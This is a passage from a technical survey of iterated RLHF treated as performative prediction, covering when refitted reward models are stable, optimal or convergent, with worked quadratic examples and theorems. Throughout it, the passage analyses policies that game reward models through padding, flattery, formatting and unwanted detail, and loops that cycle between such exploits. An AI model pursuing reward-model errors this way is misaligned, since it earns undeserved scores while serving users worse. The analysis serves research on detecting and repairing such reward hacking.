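How useful this bound is depends on the constants. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where the bound is useless and the stable model is the worst one available. In one version, φ lies between −10 and 10, the data are a single point z = 0.75φ, and the loss is −φz + φ²/2. Refitting on z gives φ = z, so each round shrinks φ to three quarters of its value and retraining converges to the stable point φ = 0. But the performative risk is −0.25φ², which is 0 at the stable point and −25 at either end of the range. Since L_z is 10 here, the theorem's bound on the distance is 15, which rules out nothing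 because every model in the range is within 10 of φ = 0. Widening the range can make the gap in risk arbitrarily large.

Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears nothing that contradicts them. They argue that the learner should anticipate how the data will respond and minimise performative risk directly. This is hard in general because performative risk can have many local minima even when the loss has one. They show that performative risk is convex, and so has no misleading local minima, if ε ≤ γ/(2β) and the data from an average of two models are no harder to predict than a mixture of the two models' data. The smoothness β bounds how fast the loss gradient changes with the data. When the data shift linearly with the parameters, performative risk can be convex however strong the shift. For some linear maps that move the data without changing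 their spread, they first estimate the response map and then minimise the risk computed from that estimate.

An RLHF developer could in principle do something similar, since training a policy against any candidate reward model reveals that candidate's D(φ), but this would be expensive. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, stability is a property of a single model, whereas optimality depends on how every possible model would do on its own data. To check stability, a developer can train one policy, label its outputs and see whether a refitted reward model fits them better, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest for predictive models in general. To check optimality directly, the developer needs a new policy and new labels for each rival reward model.

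Would the optimum be worth the expense? In the quadratic example, with squared error and λ = 2, the policy produces y = φ/2 and the performative risk is

PR(φ) = φ²(3φ/4 − 1)²

This is 0 at φ = 4/3, where short-sighted alternation already settles, and 1 at φ = 2, the reward model that serves users best. Miller and colleagues make a good case for optimality when the learner wants accurate predictions, but a developer who wants good answers has a different goal.

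### Does a stable reward model end the gaming?

Wolf and colleagues write that a stable reward model "would not be over-optimised" and would still perform optimally on its induced distribution. The claim about performance is just the definition of stability. The claim about overoptimisation, which they offer as an intuition, needs a longer argument, and it helps to write it out:

1. Refitting leaves the reward model unchanged.
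2. So no reward model in its class fits the labels on the current outputs better.
3. So it scores the current outputs at their true utility.
4. So the policy isn't profiting from errors in the score.
5. So the policy is not overoptimised.

If retraining leaves a reward model unchanged, then given enough labels we can conclude that the model is a best fit, but not that its scores are true.

Labels can be wrong. Ziegler and colleagues' labels, for example, favoured copying. If a reward model becomes stable when trained on labels that favour an exploit, it will keep rewarding that exploit.

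The reward model may also be too simple to fit the labels. Suppose that for half the prompts the utility of detail is 2y − y², as before, while for the other half detail only hurts and the utility is −y. The reward model depends on the amount of detail but not the kind of prompt, so it has one slope φ for both. With λ = 2, the policy again produces y = φ/2 everywhere, and the stable point is φ = 0.4 and y = 0.2. The reward model predicts 0.08 for every answer, but the true utility is 0.36 on the prompts that call for detail and −0.2 on the others. No slope fits these outputs better, so refitting changes nothing. The policy keeps adding unwanted detail to half its answers and receiving undeserved reward for it, which is an exploit in the ordinary sense. Gauthier and colleagues find in experiments with small neural networks that their version of the problem is more likely when the reward model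 lacks the capacity to represent true utility. They also describe a suboptimal equilibrium for linear reward models, which "Policies that anticipate the next retraining" discusses.

With comparison labels, a reward model can be stable even if the policy trained on it gives bad responses. This happens when the policy always gives the same response to a given prompt. Both responses in each pair are then identical, so every reward model has a loss of exactly log 2 and none fits better than the current one. Real policies rarely become that uniform, but Bai and colleagues found that RLHF makes responses less varied, and the less they vary, the less the labels constrain the reward model.

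Even with accurate labels, a capable enough reward model, and outputs varied enough that the current ones are scored correctly, the policy can still be overoptimised. Training follows the slope of the reward, and a reward model can be right about the value of the current output but wrong about which changes would improve it. In the quadratic example with a weak penalty of λ = 0.1, a policy that moves in small steps, with a full refit after each one, stops at the stable point y = 1.818. There, the predicted reward and the true utility are both 0.331. But true utility peaks at y = 1, where it is 1, and at y = 1.818 it falls steeply as detail increases, while the reward model's slope is still positive. Pushing the reward-model score higher therefore lowers true utility, so the policy is overoptimised by the definition used since Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though the reward model makes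 no error on the policy's current outputs.

Refitting can also leave errors in the scores of responses that the policy never tries. It corrects overrated responses fairly well, because the policy produces them and labellers see them, but underrated responses can become too rare to be labelled. At Ziegler and colleagues' setting of λ = 0.1, with scores standardised, a fully optimised policy makes a response about 485 million times rarer relative to the others if the reward model wrongly marks it down by two standard deviations. Labellers will never see it, so no refit will correct the mistake, and the loop can stabilise with an excellent kind of answer permanently out of use. Real training stops short of the full optimum, which weakens the effect but does not reverse it.

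### The reward model that rewards nothing

The quadratic example at λ = 2 has a second stable point, φ = 0, which is much worse than the one at 4/3. A reward model with φ = 0 gives every answer a score of zero. The policy stays at y = 0 because detail has a cost and earns no reward. The answers there are worthless, with a true utility of zero, so the reward model's prediction is exactly right. The reward model is stable because no φ fits the data better. It is even performatively optimal, with a performative risk of zero.

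One might object that this is a quirk of ties. At y = 0 every reward model fits perfectly, so a refit might return any of them. Perdomo and colleagues resolve ties by choosing an arbitrary minimiser, and an arbitrary choice could easily take the loop away from zero. The objection has some force. If the policy's outputs vary at all around their mean, some answers contain a little detail, the labels record that it helped, and the refit jumps from φ = 0 to φ = 2. A little exploration is enough to destroy this stable point. (The stable point near 4/3 barely moves: with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the outputs, it is at about 1.31.)

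Another way to remove ties is to make the loss strongly convex by adding a small penalty on large parameters. Gauthier and colleagues assume strong convexity because it gives the reward model a unique best response. In this example, the penalty makes matters worse. With 0.05φ² added to the loss, φ = 0 becomes the unique performative optimum, because its loss is zero and every other reward model's loss is positive. It is also stable without any tie, because at y = 0 the penalty alone determines the refit. The useful stable point moves from 1.333 to 1.224. The distance theorem now applies, but its bound is too large to be useful. On the range from φ = 0 to φ = 2, L_z is 4, ε is 1/2 and γ is 0.1, so the bound is 40, which is 20 times the length of the range.

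Whether the worthless point is stable depends on which parameters the penalty pulls towards. In an appendix on losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues penalise distance from the starting parameters instead of from zero. If the developer starts at φ = 2 and uses this penalty, a refit on the empty data at y = 0 returns φ = 2, so the worthless point is no longer stable.

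### Accurate, unchanging and useful

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, concern about accuracy under feedback long predates machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes the economy. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Simon, writing about elections, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, the curve of outcomes must cross the line where forecast and outcome are equal. The crossing may not be a good one, and there may be several, as there are at φ = 0 and φ = 4/3.

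Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, strengthens both points. He proves that accurate prediction is always possible, and can be done efficiently, however predictions influence the data, but he also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. A developer refitting a reward model can therefore have at least three different aims: a model that accurately predicts people's judgements of the policy, one that no longer changes with refitting, or one that makes the policy behave well. In the quadratic examples, these aims lead to different reward models.

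| Reward model | Error on its own policy's outputs | After a refit | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0, λ = 2 | 0 | still a best fit | 0 |
| φ = 4/3, λ = 2 | 0 | unchanged | 0.889 |
| φ = 2, λ = 2 | 1 | falls to 1 | 1 |
| φ = 0.182, λ = 0.1 | 0 | unchanged | 0.331 |
| φ = 0.4, λ = 2, two kinds of prompt | 0.28 on each kind | unchanged | 0.36 and −0.2 |

An accurate reward model is not necessarily stable either. If labellers make consistent mistakes, a reward model that exactly matched true utility would move away from it at the next refit.

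Wolf and colleagues measure the trained reward model's accuracy by comparing its scores with those of a larger gold model, and the policy's behaviour by its gold score. Both improved over their four rounds, although a little overoptimisation remained in every configuration. This doesn't test their intuition about stable reward models, because they didn't establish that any reward model had become stable. A test would have to check that refitting the reward model on fresh outputs no longer improves its fit, and then look for overoptimisation. The simulation also leaves out mistaken labels, since the gold model is used both to label the data and to score the results.

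A developer who relies on human labellers has no gold score to compare against. Refitting on the current policy's outputs can show whether the reward model has stopped changing, but a stable reward model can still have errors. To find them, the developer needs labels on responses the current policy would rarely write, such as outputs from earlier snapshots, other models or people.

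## When repeated retraining converges

If repeated retraining settles, it settles on a stable reward model. But a stable reward model can exist without retraining ever reaching it, as the quadratic example shows. The policy responds to φ with y = φ/λ, and the refit then sets the slope to 2 − y, so a full round of retraining is

φ_next = 2 − φ/λ

The stable value is φ = 2λ/(1 + λ). Each round of retraining moves φ to the other side of the stable value and multiplies the distance between them by 1/λ.

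| λ | Stable φ | φ in successive rounds | Distance from the stable φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.333 | 0.5, 1.75, 1.125, 1.438, 1.281 | halves each round |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | stays the same |
| 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.5, 1.375, 0.281, 1.648, −0.061 | grows by a quarter each round |

The loop converges when λ is above 1, alternates between two reward models forever when λ is exactly 1, and diverges when λ is below 1. At λ = 0.8, the policy's sixth output is y = 2.59, which has a true utility of −1.54, worse than an answer with no detail.

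At the threshold λ = 1, the stable output y = 2/(1 + λ) is exactly at the utility peak, y = 1. It falls short of the peak when λ is above 1. For any smooth utility curve, full rounds of retraining can't settle at an output past the peak if the reward model is a straight line through the origin and the policy fully optimises against it. Near a stable output y > 0, each round multiplies a small distance from that output by U′(y)/(λy) − 1, where U′ is the slope of the true utility. This factor lies between −1 and 1 only if U′(y) is positive and below 2λy. The overoptimised stable point at λ = 0.1 (y = 1.818) is past the peak, so the loop reaches it only if the policy moves in small steps between refits.

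### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for the convergence of repeated risk minimisation, in which each round fits the model exactly to the data that the previous model induced. Like the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, their theorem assumes that the loss is γ-strongly convex in φ (γ is its minimum curvature) and that the response map is ε-sensitive (ε limits how far the data move per unit change in φ). The theorem also assumes that the loss is β-jointly smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to φ changes by at most β per unit change in either φ or the data point z.

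If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it at a linear rate from any starting point. A linear rate means that each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most a constant factor below 1, here εβ/γ. Reducing the distance a hundredfold takes at most 7 rounds if the factor is 0.5, and at most 44 if it is 0.9.

The proof compares the refits of any two models φ and φ′, where the refit G(φ) is the model that minimises the average loss on D(φ).

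1. On the data D(φ′), the gradient of the average loss is zero at G(φ′), because G(φ′) is the minimiser.
2. Replacing D(φ′) with D(φ) moves the data by at most ε‖φ − φ′‖. By joint smoothness, the gradient at G(φ′) then changes by at most βε‖φ − φ′‖.
3. By strong convexity, the gradient on D(φ) at any point is at least γ times that point's distance from the minimiser G(φ).

Putting the last two steps together gives

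‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖φ − φ′‖

(This sketch assumes that the minimisers lie inside the parameter range. The full proof also covers minimisers on its boundary.) When εβ/γ is below 1, a round of retraining, G, shrinks the distance between any two models by a constant factor. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, G then has exactly one fixed point, the stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it.

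The policy responds differently to different reward models, which pushes their refits apart, while the curvature of the loss brings the refits closer together. Retraining is guaranteed to converge if the effect of the curvature is stronger.

The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the quadratic example with λ = 2 and squared error, for φ between 1 and 2, the constants are γ = 0.5, β = 6 and ε = 0.5. Here ε is six times the threshold γ/β, which is 0.083, yet the loop converges and halves its distance to the stable point every round. Perdomo and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of credit scoring, where 18,357 loan records represented applicants who could change three of their ten features to look safer. When they updated the classifier by a single gradient step per round, none of their settings met the corresponding theoretical condition. The classifier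 still converged when the applicants responded weakly, but it diverged when they responded strongly.

### Losing a premise

Perdomo and colleagues call the condition tight because retraining can fail to converge if any one premise is dropped. In their simplest example, the sensitivity premise does not hold. The model predicts a number φ between 0 and 1 under squared error, and the outcome is 1 if φ is below one half and 0 otherwise. Predicting 1 makes the outcome 0, and predicting 0 makes it 1, so retraining alternates between them forever and no stable point exists.

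A policy with a very small λ can behave much like this. It puts almost all its probability on the highest-scoring response and switches abruptly when another response takes the top score.

The second example drops strong convexity. The loss is βyφ, which is linear in φ, with φ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εφ. If φ is positive, y is positive too, and the lowest loss on that data is at φ = −1. The next outcome is negative, so the next refit gives φ = 1. Retraining then jumps between the two ends of the range, however small ε is. Adding a penalty (γ/2)φ² changes the refit to

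φ_next = −(εβ/γ) φ

as long as this value stays within the range. The loop now converges to 0 when ε is below γ/β, flips between φ and −φ when ε equals γ/β, and moves outward when ε is larger. Here the theorem's threshold is exact.

Joint smoothness matters for a similar reason. The loss (φ + sign(z))² is strongly convex in φ, but its gradient jumps at z = 0. Refitting with this loss gives φ_next = −1 when the outcome z is positive and +1 when it is negative. If z = εφ with ε > 0, the refits therefore alternate between −1 and +1, even if ε is so small that the data barely move.

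A stable point can exist without some of these premises, even if retraining does not converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the parameters lie in a bounded, closed and convex set, the loss is continuous and convex in φ, and the response map is ε-sensitive for some finite ε, however large. A reward model that oscillates under retraining may therefore still have a stable point.

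Smaller updates sometimes make repeated retraining converge. In the quadratic example at λ = 0.8, if the developer moves φ only halfway to each new best fit, the distance to the stable value shrinks to an eighth of its size every round, whereas under full refits it grows by a quarter. In the example with the linear loss, small gradient steps also converge to 0, while full refits alternate. Full refits overshoot in both examples because a higher φ leads to data for which the best fit is a lower φ. Partial updates don't help if a higher φ leads to data for which the best fit is even higher, since φ then keeps moving away from the stable value in one direction and smaller steps only slow it down.

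Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence for single gradient steps under a stricter condition than for full refits. With very small steps, their proof needs ε < γ/(β + γ) instead of ε < γ/β, and they leave open whether gradient steps actually require the stricter condition or only their proof does.

### How strongly the policy responds

Sensitivity depends on the policy's training, and under the KL penalty we can calculate it from the closed form for the best policy, π_φ ∝ π_ref · exp(r_φ/λ). Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to φ. The reference policy drops out, and the normalising constant contributes an average:

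∇_φ log π_φ(y | x) = (1/λ) · (∇_φ r_φ(x, y) − average of ∇_φ r_φ over the policy's responses)

A response becomes more likely if its own score rises faster than the average score, at a rate proportional to 1/λ. For any measurable feature f of a response, such as its length, the same calculation gives

change in the average of f per unit change in φ = (1/λ) · Cov(f, ∇_φ r_φ)

where Cov is the covariance over the policy's current responses. When the reference policy is a standard normal distribution and the reward is φy, the best policy is a normal distribution with mean φ/λ and the same spread. The earth mover's distance between the policies for φ and φ′ is then |φ − φ′|/λ, so ε is exactly 1/λ.

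In general, the covariance also depends on λ. A policy trained with a small λ concentrates on a few responses, so the covariance falls and a small change in φ may have no effect. However, ε bounds the policy's reaction to every change in φ, including the worst case. Consider two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, where the first scores g higher than the second. The trained policy chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/λ)). This probability rises fastest when the scores are tied, at a rate of 1/(4λ) per unit of g.

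Wolf and colleagues set λ = 0.0001 in their simulations. At that setting, moving the reward gap between two responses from −0.00046 to +0.00046 takes the optimal policy from choosing the first response 1% of the time to choosing it 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same change moves the predicted human preference only from 49.99% to 50.01%. At Ziegler and colleagues' λ = 0.1, the same swing in the policy requires the predicted preference to move from 39% to 61%. If refitting on a new sample of labels shifts the predicted preference for a near-tied pair by a fraction of a percentage point, a fully optimised policy at λ = 0.0001 may reverse its behaviour.

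Their policies did not reach that optimum, since they trained for 6,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. When training stops early, the amount of training limits the policy's response in place of λ, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. In the quadratic example, suppose the penalty is negligible and the policy starts every round at y = 0, then takes n small gradient steps of size s. It ends near y = nsφ, so ε is ns, and the loop converges if ns is below 1. A developer who trains the policy longer in each round may therefore turn a convergent loop into an oscillating one without changing how the reward model is trained.

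A developer can't determine ε from a training configuration, but can estimate it by training policies against two slightly different reward models and comparing the policies' outputs. This gives only a lower bound, because another pair of reward models may produce a larger shift.

### The curvature of the reward model's loss

Strong convexity fails for the plain Bradley–Terry loss even when the reward model is as simple as possible. Let the reward model have one parameter φ and score a response by φ times some feature, and let d be the difference in that feature between two responses. With a score gap m = φd, the curvature of the loss in φ is

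p(1 − p) · d², with p = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

The second derivative of the loss with respect to φ is 0.25d² for a tied pair, 0.045d² for a gap of three points and about 0.00005d² for a gap of ten. It can get arbitrarily close to zero, so no γ above zero works for all φ. If d is zero in every pair, the labels don't constrain φ at all. If the response with more of the feature wins every time, the loss keeps falling as φ grows and has no minimum.

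Adding a regulariser, which is a penalty on large parameters such as (γ/2)‖φ‖², fixes all three problems. Perdomo and colleagues added one to their credit classifier for this reason, with γ of about 0.054. Their classifier is a logistic regression, and the Bradley–Terry model is also a logistic regression, applied to score gaps.

A one-parameter example shows how strong the regulariser has to be. Suppose the reward is φy, the reference policy is a standard normal, and each comparison is between a response from the policy and one from the reference policy. Then ε is at least 1/λ, and β is at least about 1 because the gradient of the loss can change by about 1 per unit change in d. The theorem therefore requires γλ to be greater than 1, so γ must be above 10 when λ = 0.1.

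A regulariser of that strength flattens the reward model. At the best fit, γφ is at most half the average size of d. Together with γλ > 1, this keeps the mean of the stable policy, φ/λ, within 0.82 standard deviations of the reference policy's mean, a KL divergence of at most 1/3. In this example, the theorem therefore guarantees convergence only for loops in which the policy stays close to the reference policy.

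Reward models in practice are neural networks, and a regulariser doesn't make their loss convex. Swapping two hidden units gives a different φ with the same scores and penalty, so the loss usually has many equivalent minima, rather than the single minimum of a strongly convex loss.

Gauthier and colleagues' theory also assumes strong convexity, so they measured the curvature of the loss directly. They used a small reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units, which scored responses made of ten numbers and learned from a known utility function under squared error. Over 4,000 rounds of retraining, they computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, every 50 rounds. Its smallest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward least. Strong convexity requires this eigenvalue to be at least γ everywhere, but it was negative at all 81 checkpoints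 and fell as low as −10.2.

A loss has no negative curvature at an interior minimum, so these reward models had not reached a best fit either. The experiment therefore violated two of the theorem's assumptions, that the loss is convex and that each refit is exact. It used a toy setting without Bradley–Terry labels, and it doesn't estimate the curvature in a large reward model. But it shows that penalizing the weights, as these runs did, doesn't guarantee a convex loss even in a tiny network.

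A reward model can meet the strong convexity condition if only its final layer is trained. Gauthier and colleagues did this in their language-model experiment, freezing the rest of a pretrained network. The score is then linear in the trained parameters, so the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, and a small penalty makes it strongly convex. However, a single trained layer may be too simple to represent the true utility.

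The theorem also assumes unlimited labels. With a finite sample in each round, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to within a chosen distance of the stable point if ε is below γ/(2β). The number of samples the proof requires grows as (1/(ε × distance))^m, where m is the number of dimensions in a data point. If ε times the distance is 0.1 and m is 10, that factor is ten billion. Text has far more than ten dimensions, but Wolf and colleagues collected labels on 1,000 instructions per round.

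Wolf and colleagues conclude that iterated RLHF is not guaranteed to converge linearly. A given loop may still converge, and the slack in the quadratic and credit examples suggests that many loops may do so without meeting the condition.

### Comparing scores instead of parameters

Part of the trouble comes from measuring change in φ. The policy depends on φ only through the scores, and two networks with very different parameters can give the same scores. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) assumes instead that the data respond smoothly to the model's predictions. The loss then has to be convex in the predictions, as common losses are, but not in the network's parameters.

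This version fits reward models better. Similar scores produce similar policies, because if the scores of two reward models differ by at most u on every response, the log-probabilities of any response under their optimal policies differ by at most 2u/λ. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score gap, and capping the gap at three points keeps the curvature at 0.045 or higher.

The policy's reaction to the scores must still be weak compared with the curvature. At λ = 0.1, a difference of 0.01 in the scores changes the probability of any response by at most a factor of 1.22. At λ = 0.0001, the bound is e²⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful. Changing the distance measure removes the objection about neural networks but not the one about λ.

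### Labels that do not depend on the reward model

A more recent result also removes the requirement of a weak response, by assuming more about the labels. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supposes that the average label for an item x, when a model h is in use, is

α f*(x) + κ h(x)

Here f* is the stable signal, a part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence, such as the quality of a video. The constant α is its strength, and κ measures how much the model's own prediction feeds back into the label. (Hardt writes β for κ.) Each round refits the model with squared error and a penalty δf(x)² on large predictions, which gives

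f_next = (α f* + κ f)/(1 + δ)

Retraining converges if and only if |κ| < 1 + δ, except when it starts at the fixed point. The limit is αf*/(1 + δ − κ), a rescaled version of the stable signal f*. A developer can make retraining converge however strong the feedback is by choosing a large enough δ. For example, if the model's influence is three times as strong as the signal (α = 1, κ = 3), retraining without a penalty (δ = 0) triples the model's distance from the fixed point each round. With δ = 6, each round reduces the distance to 3/7 of its previous value, and the model converges to f*/4.

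The model can also change how often items appear, by any amount, without preventing convergence, provided that no possible item disappears completely. For squared error, the best prediction for an item is its average label, shrunk by the penalty. How often the item appears affects its weight in the total loss but not this prediction.

In RLHF, almost the only effect of the reward model is to change which responses the policy writes. A labeller who compares two given answers doesn't consult the reward model, so refitting it doesn't change the verdict, and κ is zero. If, in addition, the reward model can represent any function and every response keeps getting labels, then at any λ one refit recovers the true utility (shrunk by the penalty, if there is one) and later refits change nothing. Hardt proves the corresponding result for logistic loss, and it carries over to Bradley–Terry labels if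 the prediction is the score gap.

Real loops need more than one round because they don't meet the other two assumptions. In the quadratic example, the labels depend only on y, but the reward model is linear and the policy produces a single output. If the reward model also has a y² term and the outputs vary a little, the first refit gives 2y − y² exactly. At λ = 0.8, where retraining with the linear model diverges, the policy then moves to y = 0.714 and stays there, with a true utility of 0.918.

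Large reward models come reasonably close to satisfying the representation assumption, at least for the kinds of response in their training data. The coverage assumption is harder to satisfy. A KL-optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can write, but it can make a response so rare that labellers never see it. The reward model's score for that response may then change from one refit to the next. Retaining old comparisons helps with coverage, which is one reason developers do it (see "Keeping old data and resetting the policy").

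The labels may depend on the model after all. People get used to the style of a policy in use, and their ratings can shift toward it or against it. A developer might also use another language model as the labeller and update it along with the policy. In these cases κ isn't zero, and Hardt's condition becomes relevant.

If κ is the same for every response, the limit ranks responses correctly, but the scale of the scores is wrong. The scale doesn't matter for ranking videos, but it does for RLHF, because dividing every score by four has the same effect on the policy as multiplying λ by four. A developer could correct this by adjusting λ or rescaling the scores. Hardt also proves that rescaling the model to a fixed size after every refit recovers the ranking under positive feedback of any strength, even without a penalty. Ziegler and colleagues do something close to this when they scale the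 reward model to a standard deviation of one over the reference policy's outputs.

If κ varies between responses, the ranking can change, because Hardt's limit for an item is then its stable signal divided by 1 + δ − κ(x). Suppose δ is 3, κ is 0 for plain answers, and κ is 2 for flattering ones, because users come to like flattery more as the policy offers more of it. Plain answers keep a quarter of their stable signal and flattering ones keep half. If a plain answer has a stable signal of 1 and a flattering one has 0.6, the loop converges to scores of 0.25 and 0.30, so the reward model ranks the worse answer higher.

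Hardt shows that when the update is linear, the developer can calculate the strength of the feedback and the stable point from two consecutive refits, even if the loop is diverging. In the quadratic example at λ = 0.8, starting at φ = 1 gives 0.75 and then 1.0625. The second change is −1.25 times the first, so the stable point is (0.75 + 1.25 × 1)/(1 + 1.25), or about 0.889, and the developer can move there directly. In a model with many parameters, the single ratio becomes a matrix, and estimating it takes as many independent updates as there are parameters. The method fails if labelling standards drift between rounds, because the changes in φ then reflect both the feedback and the drift.

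## When retraining cycles or chases new exploits

Retraining can fail to converge in two ways. In a cycle, the loop returns to an earlier policy and repeats, as the quadratic example does at λ = 1 (see "When repeated retraining converges"). In exploit chasing, each repair of the reward model leads the policy to exploit an error it has not used before.

A developer has to compare the current round with earlier ones to tell whether retraining is cycling or chasing new exploits. In both cases, the policy earns high scores, labellers rate its outputs much lower, and the refit brings the scores down. If retraining is cycling, the current outputs resemble those of an earlier round, and the current reward model again overrates exploits that an earlier refit had corrected. If the policy is chasing new exploits, the reward model still scores the old ones correctly, and the current outputs don't resemble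 any in the developer's records. It then also helps to score the new outputs with the older reward models. If those models overrate them too, the error was there from the start; otherwise, the latest repair introduced it.

Cycling can occur with only two errors in the reward model, whereas chasing new exploits forever requires an unlimited supply of them. Suppose each refit uses only the latest outputs and the policy restarts from the same model every round. Apart from randomness in training, each round then depends only on the one before, so if a policy exactly matches an earlier one, the same sequence repeats forever. If only finitely many kinds of policy are possible, training must therefore eventually settle or cycle.

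### An example with three exploits

Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in four ways. Labels give the true utility of whichever answer it writes, and λ is so small that the policy always writes the answer with the highest score.

| Answer | True utility | First reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Padding | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Flattery | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Formatting | 0.2 | 1.3 |

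In the first case, the developer refits the reward model on only the latest outputs, starting from the same initial model each time, so the scores of all other answers return to their initial values. The policy begins by padding its answers. The refit lowers padding's score to 0.4, so flattery now scores highest, at 1.4, and the policy switches to it. The next refit lowers flattery's score to 0.3, but its data contain no padded answers, so padding returns to 1.5. The policy alternates between padding and flattery forever.

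This loop has no stable point, because whichever type of answer the policy writes, refitting the reward model on it moves the policy to a different type. Refitting on honest answers gives padding the highest score, 1.5. Refitting on padding puts flattery highest at 1.4, and refitting on flattery or formatting puts padding highest at 1.5.

Now suppose that every refit keeps the earlier corrections.

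| Round | Latest outputs only | True utility | All corrections kept | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | padding | 0.4 | padding | 0.4 |
| 2 | flattery | 0.3 | flattery | 0.3 |
| 3 | padding | 0.4 | formatting | 0.2 |
| 4 | flattery | 0.3 | honest | 1.0 |
| 5 | padding | 0.4 | honest | 1.0 |

After three repairs, the policy gives the honest answer and keeps giving it. Its answers get worse for two rounds before that, because the first reward model happens to rank the exploits in their true order. A developer who stopped after round 3 would conclude that refitting did harm. With a fourth exploit, the policy would not give the honest answer until round 5, and Wolf and colleagues ended their simulation at round 4.

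Weaker optimisation exposes the exploits faster. With λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all four answers equally often, the optimal policy pads 66% of the time, flatters 24%, formats 9% and answers honestly 0.4%. A sample of 1,000 outputs contains many examples of each exploit, so one refit corrects all three, and the next policy answers honestly 99.6% of the time.

That success is temporary if the developer refits on only the latest outputs, because the honest policy stops producing the data that kept the reward model correct. The chance that 1,000 outputs from the honest policy include all three exploits is about 16%. Any missing exploit returns to its first score, and the next policy writes overrated answers at least 95% of the time. In the developer's records, the repair would appear to work for one round and then fail for no clear reason.

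### Cycles in the preferences themselves

The alternation above comes from lost corrections, but another kind of cycle can arise even when every labeller reports their preferences honestly. Suppose a third of labellers rank brief answers first, thorough second and friendly third. Another third rank them thorough, friendly, brief, and the rest rank them friendly, brief, thorough. Majorities of two thirds then prefer brief to thorough, thorough to friendly, and friendly to brief, so no single score per answer can reproduce these majority preferences.

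If the policy writes mostly brief answers, nearly every informative pair contains one, and a reward model refitted on those pairs ranks friendly answers highest. The policy shifts to friendly answers, then to thorough ones, and in the third round back to brief ones. In every round, labellers prefer the new policy's answers to the old one's 67% of the time, so a developer who compares each policy only with its predecessor would record steady progress. Pooling the comparisons from a full cycle gives the three types of answer equal scores.

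Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse such loops for Identity Preference Optimization, a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, with no reward model in between. The best policy in each round has a familiar form:

π_next(i) ∝ reference(i) · exp(W(i)/λ)

W(i) is the probability that response i beats a response from the pool that labellers compare it with. It replaces the reward model's score and changes with the pool. The developer also chooses s, the fraction of the pool that comes from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. Another setting, m, determines how closely the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (replaced every round).

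For three responses that beat each other in a circle, each winning with probability 1/2 + c, an equal mix of the three is a fixed point. Each round of training rotates a small deviation from the equal mix and multiplies its size by

√(m² + c²s²/(3λ²))

If this factor is above 1, the deviation grows and the policy oscillates. In the example with three groups of labellers, c is 1/6. With a fixed reference and all comparisons drawn from the current policy, the policy oscillates when λ is below 0.096. At λ = 0.05 the factor is 1.92, and drawing half the pool from a fixed source reduces it to 0.96, just low enough for the deviation to die out. Replacing the reference every round makes the factor greater than 1 at any λ, because each round adds its win rates to the total from all earlier rounds.

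Chen and colleagues also prove a condition for convergence from any starting policy, whatever the preferences:

m + (s/2λ) · ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

P is the table of win probabilities, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. In the example, with m = 0 and s = 1, this guarantees convergence when λ is above 0.144. Neither result applies when λ is between 0.096 and 0.144.

When labellers' preferences do form a consistent order, the policy settles, but it concentrates on the top-ranked response as s/(λ(1 − m)) grows. With m = 1, it ends up producing only that response. As noted earlier, comparisons between identical responses provide no information for a refit.

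To test the theory, they built small preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people scored on several attributes. Of the tables they kept, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 had a consistent order. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, oscillations in the cyclic tables grew as m or s/λ increased, though the amount varied widely between tables. The simulation involved no language model. They also picked a random attribute to decide each pair, so A and B might be compared on one attribute and B and C on another. This creates cycles that the same people might not show if they judged whole answers. The 118 tables therefore show that cycles can destabilise the loop, but they are weak evidence about how often human preferences are cyclic.

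A retraining loop can even keep changing without repeating itself or encountering new errors. Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that when several decision makers predict the same outcome and update too aggressively, the system can go from stable to unstable to formally chaotic. This is only an analogy for RLHF, where one developer usually refits one reward model.

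### Does retraining have to run out of exploits?

The loop that keeps its corrections suggests a general argument:

1. The reward model overrates finitely many kinds of response.
2. If the policy relies on one of them, the labelled sample contains it.
3. The labels show its true utility.
4. The refit corrects its score, keeps the earlier corrections and introduces no new error.
5. So each repair removes at least one overrated kind, and after finitely many repairs the policy relies on none.

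The conclusion follows from the premises and is slightly stronger than it looks, because an exploit matters only if it scores higher than the honest answer. The policy in the example would never choose a kind of response with a true utility of 0.1 and a score of 0.9, so nobody would need to correct its score. The loop that refits only on the latest outputs violates premise 4, and cyclic preferences violate premise 3 because there is no single utility for the labels to reflect.

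Few studies from 2025 and 2026 follow a policy from one repair to its next exploit. Most of those repair written rules or test code instead of a learned reward model, but they are still relevant to the premises.

### How many exploits there are

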